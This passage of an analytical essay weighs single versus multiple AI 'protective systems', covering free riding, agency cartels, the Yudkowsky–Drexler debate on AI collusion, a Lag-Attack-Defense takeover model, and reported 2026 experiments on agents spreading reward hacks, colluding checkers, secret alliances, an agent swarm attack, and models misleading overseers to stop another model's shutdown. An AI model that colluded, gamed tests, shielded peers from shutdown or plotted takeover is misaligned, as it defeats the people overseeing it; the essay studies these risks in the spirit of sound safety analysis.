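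Preventing the release of an engineered pathogen is mostly a weakest-link problem, so extra care in laboratories that are already well monitored achieves little, and countries may lower their standards towards those of the least willing. If each of 190 countries has an independent 1% chance of a serious lapse in a given year, the chance of at least one is 85%. Rich countries would do well to pay for monitoring in places that can't or won't pay for it themselves.

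Repairing a newly discovered flaw in widely used software is a best-shot problem, because the first defender to write a good patch can give it to everyone. If five operators each have an independent 30% chance of writing one within a day, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. But each may wait for another to do it. A central protector could get the same benefit by paying five separate teams.

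Searching for a rogue AI that has hidden copies of itself on computers around the world is closer to a total-effort problem, since the chance of finding it depends on how much searching everyone does in total. Free riding is severe in such problems. In Varian's analysis, the group member with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work.

Suppose five countries could each pay for search teams at $3 million a team. The first team would save each country $4 million in expected damage, the second $2 million, the third $1 million and the fourth $0.5 million. One country would pay for the first team, although each would prefer that another did. No country would pay for a second, because it would spend $3 million to save itself $2 million. But the second team is worth $10 million to all five combined, and the third is worth $5 million, so they should have three teams but will get only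 one. A central authority could tax all five and hire the other two. The countries could also agree to share the cost, if they trusted each other to pay.

Free riding can make a group of protectors worse than a single one. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) showed that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable when the people in it count on each other. For example, a careful inspector working alone might miss 5% of dangerous shipments. If three inspectors each relax because of the other two, and so miss 40% each, together they would miss 6.4%. AI systems don't get lazy in this way, but their operators can save money by running them less often or using cheaper models.

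### When good systems interact badly

Another objection to having many protectors is that they can fail through their effects on each other, even when each works as its designers intended. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary Friday evening in San Francisco. Competing AI systems book tables that people may not need, and the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though fully booked restaurants have empty tables.

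Protective systems could run into similar trouble. Suppose one operator's system scans a neighbour's network for a rogue AI. The neighbour's system classifies the scan as an attack and blocks it. The first system then treats the sudden loss of access as a sign that the rogue AI controls the network, and tries to force its way in. Each response is reasonable given the information that system has. A single protector would recognize the scan as its own.

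Trivedi and colleagues argue that people who think a single well-aligned AI would be easier to make safe than many are comparing a single system at its best with a group of systems that nobody understands. Many AIs can race to the bottom, get stuck or collude deliberately, but societies already have tools for managing many actors, including regulation and reputation systems. A single AI still has to operate among people, institutions and other software that react to it. If its designers ignored those reactions, the problems will appear after release, when they are hardest to fix. And if a lone AI is slightly misaligned, no other system can make up for it.

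The reply is right that a single protector would still affect how others behave. Attackers will study it and change their methods, and hospitals may neglect their own security because they rely on it. But the reply doesn't show that several protectors would have fewer accidents than one, and Trivedi and colleagues accept that decentralisation guarantees nothing by itself. Rules agreed in advance could prevent many clashes, for example by requiring operators to announce their scans, but somebody would have to anticipate each type of clash.

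Adding operators also makes a clash more likely. If each pair of operators has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious clash in a year, five operators have about a 1% chance of at least one, and 50 operators have about a 71% chance. If the systems share a fifth of their misses, nearly all the benefit of redundancy comes from the first three. A society would probably detect attacks better with a few very different systems than with dozens of similar ones.

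## Whether competing protectors would merge or collude

Several protective systems can check one another only while they stay separate. They might merge under one authority, or they might stay formally independent but quietly agree to be lenient with one another. The second possibility is collusion, in which systems or operators that are supposed to check one another cooperate against the people they are supposed to protect. Philosophers and economists argued about both possibilities long before AI, because some libertarians wanted competing companies to replace the police and the courts.

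### From rival agencies to one

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a place with no government. People there first defend themselves, then form groups whose members defend each other. One quarrelsome member can keep calling on all the others for help, which soon becomes tiresome, so some people start selling protection as a business.

Sooner or later, customers of two agencies quarrel, and each agency thinks its own customer is in the right. Nozick considers what happens if the agencies fight. If one usually wins, the loser's customers move to the winner. If each wins near its own base, people join the agency that is stronger where they live, and a border forms. If they are evenly matched, they get tired of fighting and agree to obey a third party that judges their disputes. In all three cases, almost everyone in a given area ends up under one system.

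Ordinary markets don't usually end this way. According to Nozick, protection is different because its value depends on how strong everyone else's protection is. A car still gets its owner to work when other people have better ones, but protection from the second-best agency may be worth very little in a dispute with a customer of the best.

The dominant agency then stops outsiders from using methods it considers unreliable to punish its customers. Nozick thinks it owes those outsiders compensation because they can no longer enforce their own rights, and the cheapest way to compensate them is to protect them too. The agency has then become a small state without anyone planning it.

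The third route is most relevant to AI protectors of about equal strength. Members of a multipolar active shield would need some way to settle disputes, such as whether a raid on a laboratory was lawful. If they all had to obey one judge, that judge would have the final say over protection, and the arrangement would be centralised even though each member still owned its own machines. Nozick was content with this outcome because he thought a state limited to protection could be just. However, he explains how a dominant agency arises but not what would keep it within those limits.

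### Peace agreements and cartels

Nozick's agencies merge openly, but the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that they could also stay separate and form a cartel. Agencies will fight unless they can make agreements. If they can, they will meet regularly, share records and punish any member that ignores a ruling, for example by refusing to settle disputes with it. They could then use the same punishment on a member that cuts its prices, or on a newcomer. If Cowen is right, the agencies will either fight or form a cartel that would be hard to tell apart from a government.

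Bryan Caplan and Edward Stringham replied in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (2003) that Cowen had treated two kinds of agreement as one. Some agreements enforce themselves because nobody gains by breaking them, while others give every member a reason to cheat. The made-up payoffs below illustrate the difference for two agencies.

| Agreement | Both keep it | One breaks it | Both break it |
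|---|---|---|---|
| Use the same judge | 10 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Charge the same high price | 10 each | 15 for the breaker, 2 for the other | 5 each |

An agency has no reason to abandon the common judge, because that would lead to a fight, but it does have a reason to undercut the common price, because that wins customers from its rival. Banks, for example, can agree on a standard form of cheque and still compete for customers. Caplan and Stringham argued that the history of such network industries before antitrust law supports their view, because firms cooperated on standards without managing to fix prices.

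Cowen could answer that the cartel will refuse to settle disputes with the price-cutter, so that breaking the price agreement also has a payoff of 0, but members may want to break this boycott too. An agency that joins it will have to fight whenever one of its customers has a dispute with a customer of the price-cutter, and its own customers will dislike that.

The distinction is sound, but it is less reassuring when the same few agencies deal with each other for years. Suppose that after one agency undercuts the other, both charge the low price from then on. Undercutting earns an agency 15 once and then 5 a round, while keeping to the agreed price earns it 10 a round. If the chance of another round is always at least 50%, keeping to the agreed price earns at least as much on average. Unlike banks, protectors can also use force against a member that breaks the agreement.

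An agreement among AI protectors to use a common format for reporting attacks is like the agreement on a judge, since an operator gains nothing by sending alarms that the others can't read. An agreement to keep quiet about each other's failures is more like the price agreement. Each operator could win customers by exposing a rival, so the agreement would break easily if customers care about the failure and can leave. If governments are the operators, the silence could last much longer because their citizens can't easily switch.

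### The law on agreements between AI companies

American courts may soon have to decide whether AI companies have made an agreement and, if so, which kind. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that the subscribers allege the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. American law allows competitors to hold the same opinion, and even to act alike, as long as each decides for itself. The subscribers therefore need to show that the public statements were part of an agreement.

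Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. The US Chamber of Commerce then published *AI & Antitrust* (2026) in November. Most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

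A safety agreement and a cartel can require the same conduct. If four companies agree to delay their next models by six months, customers wait longer for a better product whether the companies wanted to prevent a disaster or to save money. A slowdown also belongs in the second row of the table, since each company would gain by carrying on while the others stopped. It therefore needs inspections and penalties, which the companies could also use to keep prices high.

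Sharing warnings is easier to separate from price-fixing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected American companies from antitrust claims when they exchanged information about cyber threats, but it did not permit them to fix prices, divide up markets or boycott anyone. A similar rule could let operators of protective systems warn each other about a new pathogen. It would not cover an agreement to hold back a model, which is the harder and more important case.

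### Why very capable systems might leave people out

Laws against collusion deter people and companies with the threat of fines and prison. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it, thinks that AI systems much cleverer than people would cooperate with each other whatever their designers intended. He considers it arrogant to assume that people could get 20 such systems to betray one another if all of them would do better by working together. In his view, the systems would understand what people were trying to do and look for a way round it.

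Competing protectors would not need to share any goals to merge or collude. Suppose two systems want completely different things, and each values a world it controls at 100 and a world the other controls at 0. Each assigns a value of 10 to a world where people stay in charge, because people let it do a little of what it wants but might switch it off.

| Outcome | Value to system A | Value to system B |
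|---|---|---|
| People stay in control | 10 | 10 |
| A takes control | 100 | 0 |
| B takes control | 0 | 100 |
| They take control together and toss a coin for it | 50 on average | 50 on average |

Both prefer the coin toss to human control, even though each has a 50% chance of getting nothing. If a failed attempt is also worth 0, they will try whenever they think the chance of success is above 20%.

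The result would be different if the two systems' goals were exact opposites, so that whatever one gained the other lost. The coin toss would then gain them nothing on average, and one of them might well side with people. Yudkowsky accepts this, but doubts that anyone can produce such a pair with current training methods, which give developers little precise control over a system's goals.

One critic objected that any alliance between such systems would be temporary, because each would betray the other once it was strong enough. This is probably true of many alliances, but a betrayal after the systems had taken control would not help the people who had lost it. A better objection is that people can be allies too, since system A could offer to help them stop system B in return for more freedom. Yudkowsky answers that very capable systems could predict each other's behavior and so know which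 promises to trust, whereas people could not understand the systems well enough to join such a bargain. If people did understand a system that well, he adds, they could deal with that one system without needing several.

Adding more systems could make a plot harder, but this depends on how alike they are. Suppose there are 20 systems instead of two, and people allow them the same total as before, so human control is now worth 1 to each. An equal chance of control is worth 5 to each. If each of the other 19 systems has an independent 10% chance of reporting the plot to people who can stop it, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. Joining is then worth only about 0.7, so a system does better by staying loyal. If the other 19 are copies that always make the same choice, the chance that nobody reports the plot is 90%, and joining is worth 4.5, more than staying loyal.

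### Drexler's answer

Eric Drexler, who proposed the active shield in 1986, debated Yudkowsky on this point in 2022. Drexler thought the belief that advanced AIs would inevitably collude had put researchers off a promising approach to safety. He wanted people to get trustworthy answers from systems they could not trust individually, by having some propose solutions and others criticise them. The critics would have different training and information and opposing objectives, and any one of them might expose a deception.

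Drexler listed conditions that make collusion harder. He had in mind systems that answer questions, and the conditions suit those better than they suit protective systems that constantly watch each other.

| Collusion is harder when | How well mutually watching protectors fit |
|---|---|
| It needs many participants | Well, unless a few of the systems could overpower the rest |
| One defector can ruin it | Well, if people can check a report and act on it |
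| Histories and objectives differ | Partly, since rival models may learn from the same data |
| Communication is limited | Badly, because the systems must exchange warnings |
| Each decision stands alone | Badly, because they deal with each other repeatedly |
| They know little about their strategic situation | Badly, because they have to work out who might attack |

Operators could still use Drexler's method for parts of the work. For example, one system might propose a repair to a hospital's software, a second might try to break the repair, and a third might compare the results, without remembering earlier cases or knowing whose hospital it was. Simpler software could do the continuous monitoring. Operators can also rerun a system many times from the same saved state under different circumstances to see how it behaves, which makes deception riskier for the system.

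Readers objected that copies of one model might cooperate because each expects the others to reason as it does. They also said that language models learn from much the same text, which makes it hard to keep them ignorant of their situation, and that companies want to connect them to the internet. Drexler replied that he was claiming only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that doesn't would not refute him. He would count a group of copies as a single source of information. His logic is sound, but a government choosing a protective system also needs to know whether companies will build the arrangements that prevent collusion.

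Yudkowsky did not claim to have a proof. He accepted that some possible set of 20 superintelligent systems would fail to cooperate, and that developers might get fairly weak systems to work against each other. But he asked how those weak systems would be used to protect the world from stronger ones six months later. Drexler proposed using them to prepare defences while the defenders still had far more physical resources than any future attacker, and to test those defences in mock battles. A stronger system could then make any plan but would have little power to carry it out.

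Yudkowsky also thought it was dangerous to give an AI the job of watching others. Systems that look for deception in each other have to be good at thinking about deception. He preferred to build one system that thought only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that would go off if it started thinking about minds at all. His objection to mutually watching protectors is serious, but it applies nearly as strongly to a single central one. A central system that hunts for terrorists and rogue AIs also has to think about how they might deceive it.

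### Could AI systems merge?

Very capable systems might go beyond a coin toss and merge. In one version of the idea, they would read each other's code, bargain over how much each deserved, and adopt a single new set of goals reflecting the bargain. Outsiders might still see several systems under several operators, but the systems would act as one.

Foresight Institute acknowledges part of this danger. People have to guess whether others will keep their promises, but AI agents whose code is open could prove facts about each other and predict exactly how each would respond to an offer. Andrew Critch and colleagues found that such agents might cooperate where people would normally expect them not to. Such cooperation could make useful new institutions possible, but the institute warns that AIs could also "out-cooperate" humans by making binding commitments that humans can't match.

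The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey thinks the possibility of AIs colluding undermines much of the argument of *Gaming the Future*. He points out that the US Constitution, the book's model, works because politicians have a limited ability to collude. If AIs cooperate with each other much better than they cooperate with people, they could treat each other fairly and still act towards people like an unchecked government.

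He draws a comparison with cats, which have been remarkably successful at getting humans to feed them, stroke them and pay for their medical care. But humans also talk to each other, agree that cats should be spayed, and organise vets to do it. Cats have no way to take part in that decision, and a better balance of power among humans would not help them.

McCluskey is less certain than Yudkowsky that AIs would merge. An AI's goals may not exist as a clear formula that others could read, and an AI could show its partners one program while running another. He also expects AIs at roughly human level to be bad at merging, because evolution selected humans heavily for understanding other humans, and developers have less reason to train AIs for that kind of understanding. That would leave some time before AIs merged, though he can't say how much or what people would do with it.

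He also disagrees with Foresight Institute's suggestion that merged AIs would repeat the failures of Soviet planning. Companies that pay employees in shares give them a common goal and often leave them freer to choose their own methods. Merged AIs could likewise share one goal while their parts tried different ways of reaching it. If he is right, inefficiency would not stop protective systems from merging.

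McCluskey prefers Drexler's approach and gives it a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution with the help of advanced AI. He thinks its drawbacks are bearable, but expects that ordinary software developers won't accept them unless many people are worried about AI collusion.

### How cheating spreads among AI agents

Nobody can yet experiment on superintelligent systems, but researchers can test whether today's models keep to a rule when they see other models break it. Vaid (2026) did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents ran on six leading commercial models, though about four-fifths of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

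Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents were told not to get round the tests and to explain the problem if they could not finish. An honest agent submitted correct code that failed the faulty test, or reported the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that passed the test anyway. In most experiments, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it.

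The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of these experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |

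Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission to cheat. Telling lone agents in one sentence that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat, without any teammate's example. But agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, which may be why many copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. The cheating in these networks did not carry over to a second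 problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, where agents moved directly to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest teammate warned agents before the check had accepted the cheat, 20% of them cheated, compared with 82% when the warning came afterward.

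Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. This is not enough evidence to call Anthropic's models safe, because Vaid tested only one of them and cites another study in which an earlier one, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The agents in these experiments were solving programming problems and did not plot against anybody, but protective systems could pick up bad habits in the same way. Suppose several operators share a log of how their systems handled suspicious DNA orders, and one system clears a difficult order without completing the required checks. If the log marks the case as properly closed, the other systems may learn to skip those checks too. Operators could reduce this danger by independently confirming decisions before marking them as accepted. Including a model that reliably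 reports faults would also help, as long as somebody reads its reports before the shortcut becomes normal.

### When two checkers stop checking

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied something closer to mutual watching. Two agents each examined a piece of code and then approved or rejected the other's work. The rule allowed an agent to approve only after reading the other's complete log, but the logs were always too large for the channel between them, so the rule always required rejection. The agents earned points for judging correctly whether the other had done its task properly. It usually had, so approving usually earned points. An episode counted as collusion when both agents approved without the logs.

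Cahyono saved 15 pairs for each of three models once they had started colluding, and then tried several ways to stop them.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The agents learned that rewards had stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| A message named the violation and took away points | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Both agents lost their memory and rewards stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

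The figures are the share of later episodes in which both agents still approved each other's work. When Cahyono replaced only one agent in a pair and stopped the rewards, the newcomer never approved without the log, but the old agent still did in 56% to 99% of its decisions. When the rewards continued, the newcomer often learned to collude too. Even a newcomer that was a different model did so within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

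These results suggest that if a government caught two protective systems approving each other's work without checking it, replacing one with a competitor's product would often fail to stop the collusion while the old incentive remained. Wiping both agents' memories worked, but a protective system needs to remember past attackers. The best remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Once the channel could carry the complete logs, the agents that had colluded approved only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work, about as few as agents with no history of collusion.

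This was mild collusion, since the agents were waiving a rule they could not satisfy and the work they approved was mostly good. But protective systems could easily face such rules too. If the law required each system to read everything the others had recorded before approving their decisions, and there was too much to read, the systems might start approving each other's decisions automatically.

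### Prices, secret alliances and a real attack

Caplan and Stringham expected price agreements to be fragile. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three to eight AI agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. This may have been unusually easy because the agents behaved so much alike. Even so, banning private messages between protective systems would not by itself prevent collusion.

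Agents with conflicting instructions can also fight. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different language, without telling them about each other. The copies assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. In many of the truces, the agents undid their sabotage and asked for a person to step in. Cowen's problem applies here too. People would want protective systems to be good at ending such fights, but a system that is good at reaching a truce with its rivals may also be good at reaching other agreements with them.

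Some models will join a secret alliance even when they are told that it is unfair. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered 12 models a private channel or secret advice that they could share with one partner in a game, and described both as unfair to the other players. Ten of the models accepted at least 98% of the time, while the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret advice, but only 3% of these alliances went ahead because it nearly always chose Claude as its partner and Claude refused.

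The refusals depended heavily on wording. When the offer didn't mention unfairness, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the advice about half the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the advice 90% of the time. Claude had also refused tools that were open to every player, so its earlier refusals were poor evidence that it objected to unfairness. The models were supposed to win these games, and some of the models were several years old. Still, an operator can't assume a system will refuse a secret alliance just because it refuses one labelled as wrong.

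The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can organise themselves outside such games. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very hard cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to others. Around 700 joined the attack.

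Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in late August that there was no evidence that any agent had tried to report the group or stop it. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), he suggests that agents probably came across the group only if they were already looking for ways to cheat on the test, so those most likely to object may never have known about it. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models less inclined to refuse cyber tasks. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often well-monitored agents would do the same thing, but it does show that giving agents separate assignments isn't enough to make them independent.

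Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the one it watches, ideally from a different family. He also notes OpenAI's view that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent helped cause the incident by teaching them to defer to other agents. Developers train agents this way so that they can share large tasks, and the same skill would help a protective system that had to coordinate a fast response.

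### Whether AI systems report each other

If AI systems are to keep watch on each other, they must also be willing to have one another switched off. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested eight models on tasks in which doing the job honestly would lead to another model's shutdown. All eight sometimes protected the other model without being told to, for example by giving misleading information or interfering with the shutdown. They did this more often for models that had been cooperative in the past, in up to 99% of cases, but they sometimes protected uncooperative ones too.

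The researchers suggested that the cause might be a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A replication on five of the models found the same general pattern, although the rates for one model differed by more than 20 percentage points. It also tested four models with the AI facing shutdown replaced by a human employee facing job loss, and found no significant difference. That fits a general reluctance to harm others much better than loyalty among AIs. Either motive would be a problem for a protective system if shutting down a faulty member depended on an honest report from another member that had worked well with it for years.

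Developers can make honest reports more likely. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) gave coding agents a formal way to report faulty tests, along with a policy against cheating. The agents cheated significantly less and detected more of the faults. But agents also need somebody who can act on what they report. Vaid cites a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which some agents in a research group told the others about a cheat but had no way to stop it from spreading.

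A system that reports another also has to persuade whoever receives the report. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which person to hire. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, and facts that only one of them knew pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A protective system that had found evidence against one of the others could be outvoted in the same way, so it should be able to take that evidence to people without first persuading the other systems.

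## Whether one system could overpower the others

Protective systems will stop checking one another if one of them can defeat all the rest, even if they never collude. Whether one can do so depends on how far ahead it is and how quickly it can attack compared with how quickly the others can prepare defences.

### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who tentatively preferred many AIs to one, also tried to work out which outcome is more likely. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model has two AIs, a leader and a follower that starts later. Each goes through a "takeoff", which ends when the AI is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The leader then attacks and the follower builds its defences, each as soon as it can. The attack permanently disables the follower unless its defences are finished.

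Suppose that takeoff takes *T* days, that the follower starts *L* days after the leader, and that attacking takes *A* days and defending takes *D*. The leader's attack comes on day *T* + *A*, and the follower's defences are ready on day *L* + *T* + *D*. Takeoff time is the same on both sides and cancels out, so the leader wins if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

The follower therefore has to make up for its lag as well as match the leader's speed. If attacking and defending both take ten days, a one-day lead is enough for the leader to win.

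Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through two numerical cases, given here in days.

| | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Defences ready, compared with the attack | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead, fast attack | 60 | 6 | 3 | 57 days too late | Almost 100% |
| Short lead, slow attack | 15 | 30 | 3 | 12 days early | About 0.3% |

These times are averages, and each is uncertain. In the second case, the standard deviation is 3 days for the lag, 3 for the attack and 1 for the defence, which combine to √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days. The leader would have to beat the average by 12 days, or 2.75 standard deviations, which has about a 0.3% chance of happening. In the first case, no plausible variation in these times would save the follower.

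But nobody knows these quantities to within three days. If the lag and the attack time in the second case each had a standard deviation of 10 days, the leader's chance of winning would rise from 0.3% to about 20%.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leading AI wins if defending takes longer than attacking, or if the other AIs lag behind it by longer than an attack takes. They provisionally think that both conditions are fairly likely. In one of their illustrations, the lag is probably months, attack and defence take days, and the leader has at least a 92% chance of winning. The model therefore leans towards one dominant AI, although they hope for many.

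### Which assumptions change the result

The simple model rests on eight assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four in detail and discuss the others briefly.

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The leader can only attack and the follower can only defend | Little changes, because a follower that attacks risks being hit first |
| Both act as soon as they can | A leader may hold back if a failed attack would cost it a lot |
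| Both know who is ahead | Each becomes more likely to defend |
| There are only two AIs | A single winner becomes less likely |
| Finished defences always work and unfinished ones never do | Relative strength and the course of takeoff begin to matter |
| They meet only once | Left for later work |
| Neither knows what the other has chosen | The leader must consider whether its attack will prompt a defence |
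| They cannot strike a bargain | If they can, several AIs are more likely to survive |

Whether a leader should attack its rival can depend heavily on how bad failure would be. Suppose the leader values winning at 100 and leaving its rival alone at 60. If it values a failed attack at 50, attacking is the better choice whenever the chance of success is above 20%. If the rival and its allies would respond so harshly that the leader values failure at 0, the chance has to be above 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it may be easier to influence what AIs believe and value in this way than to change attack times, defence times or lags directly.

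Having more rivals also helps, because a leader can become the only survivor only if it defeats every rival before that rival's defences are ready. If its attack takes 10 days and three rivals finish their defences on days 8, 20 and 40, the leader destroys the last two but not the first. People then have to rely on the one surviving rival, which may not be aligned. Extra rivals also add little protection if they are copies of one model.

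Encouraging more AI projects would shorten the lag between them, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are not sure this would make people safer overall. More projects would make it harder for humanity to agree never to build AIs that seek power, and harder to find and disable any that somebody built.

The model also assumes that the follower cannot begin to defend itself until its own takeoff is over. Real operators can start now, using people and weaker AIs, and this matters a great deal for protective systems. If they repaired their software before the leader was ready to attack it, a lead of 60 days would be worth much less. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend automated patching partly for this reason, and it would help against a rogue AI whether or not the model is right.

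### How far ahead the leader is

In June 2026, Cotra wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. That would make the lag longer than in either numerical case. But today's companies are not yet in the situation the model describes, because none is known to have an AI that could permanently disable its rivals in days or weeks. For now, attack time is probably much longer than the lag.

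Outsiders also can't measure the lag well, because companies do not release everything they build. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones, including a version of Claude that produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. More than two dozen sources described the companies' internal debates, including whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If one company did this, its rivals could no longer buy or test its best model, and its lead could grow without their noticing. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

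Better data appeared in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before it is trained to do particular jobs. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing it would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for the AI evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Their measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the later rate, a three-month lead amounts to a difference of about 0.039 in this measure, compared with about 0.006 at the earlier rate.

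The speed-up may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the website LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that the delayed research and unused computing power then produced their gains all at once. If so, progress should slow again when the backlog is gone.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of a lead. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes do not show the break seen in OpenAI's loss data. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra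 output. But in April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and attributed it to reasoning models.

None of this shows that OpenAI is widening its lead. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and loss falls over time in both. If every company speeds up equally, the lag in months between them stays the same.

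### How a few months could become a large gap

Cotra worries that the same lead in months could come to mean a much larger gap in ability. Suppose, as a simplification, that an AI's abilities double every year. A company that is three months ahead then has an AI about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If AI takes over AI research and the doubling time falls to a month, the same three-month lead makes the company's AI eight times as capable. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with such a lead would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'. Other AIs and ordinary institutions might then be unable to defend against it.

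Her argument also fits the Lag-Attack-Defense model. In the second numerical case, the follower was almost certain to survive. If better AI made both attack and defence ten times as fast, the attack would take 3 days instead of 30, and the defence 0.3 days instead of 3. With the lag still at 15 days, the leader would attack about 12 days before the follower was ready. Both sides gain the same speedup, but the follower can't use its faster defence until it has caught up.

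If the lag also shrank by a factor of ten, to 1.5 days, the follower would survive. The lag could shrink that much if rivals could buy the leader's best AI and use it for their own research, as they could under Cotra's proposal that companies sell whatever they use internally. But she warns that keeping several companies level tightens the race, which leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe.

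In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues use "dominance doctrine" for the extreme version of the view that one system could overpower the others. Its supporters expect that once AI does nearly all AI research, any lead can only grow, until the leader can easily destroy its opponents' defences. Others expect AI to replace much human work without ever enabling one country or company to defeat all the rest.

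AI is already speeding up AI research, though nobody knows by how much. METR (2026) cites two estimates of how much AI raises researchers' productivity, about fourfold in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview and about twofold in METR's own work. Both are self-reported and come with strong warnings. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive. A twofold speed-up is far short of the runaway growth that the dominance doctrine requires. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. A three-month lead would then be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

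Beren Millidge, the blogger who contrasts AI monotheism with AI polytheism, expects several systems to remain roughly equal in power. In a talk in December 2025, Millidge argued that runaway self-improvement requires non-diminishing returns to intelligence, but most real-world returns diminish. A system can also be "more powerful than anybody" without being "more powerful than everybody", and when one competitor gets too strong, the others have a reason to join forces against it. Similarly, in nature, a very successful species creates an opportunity for others that specialise in countering it.

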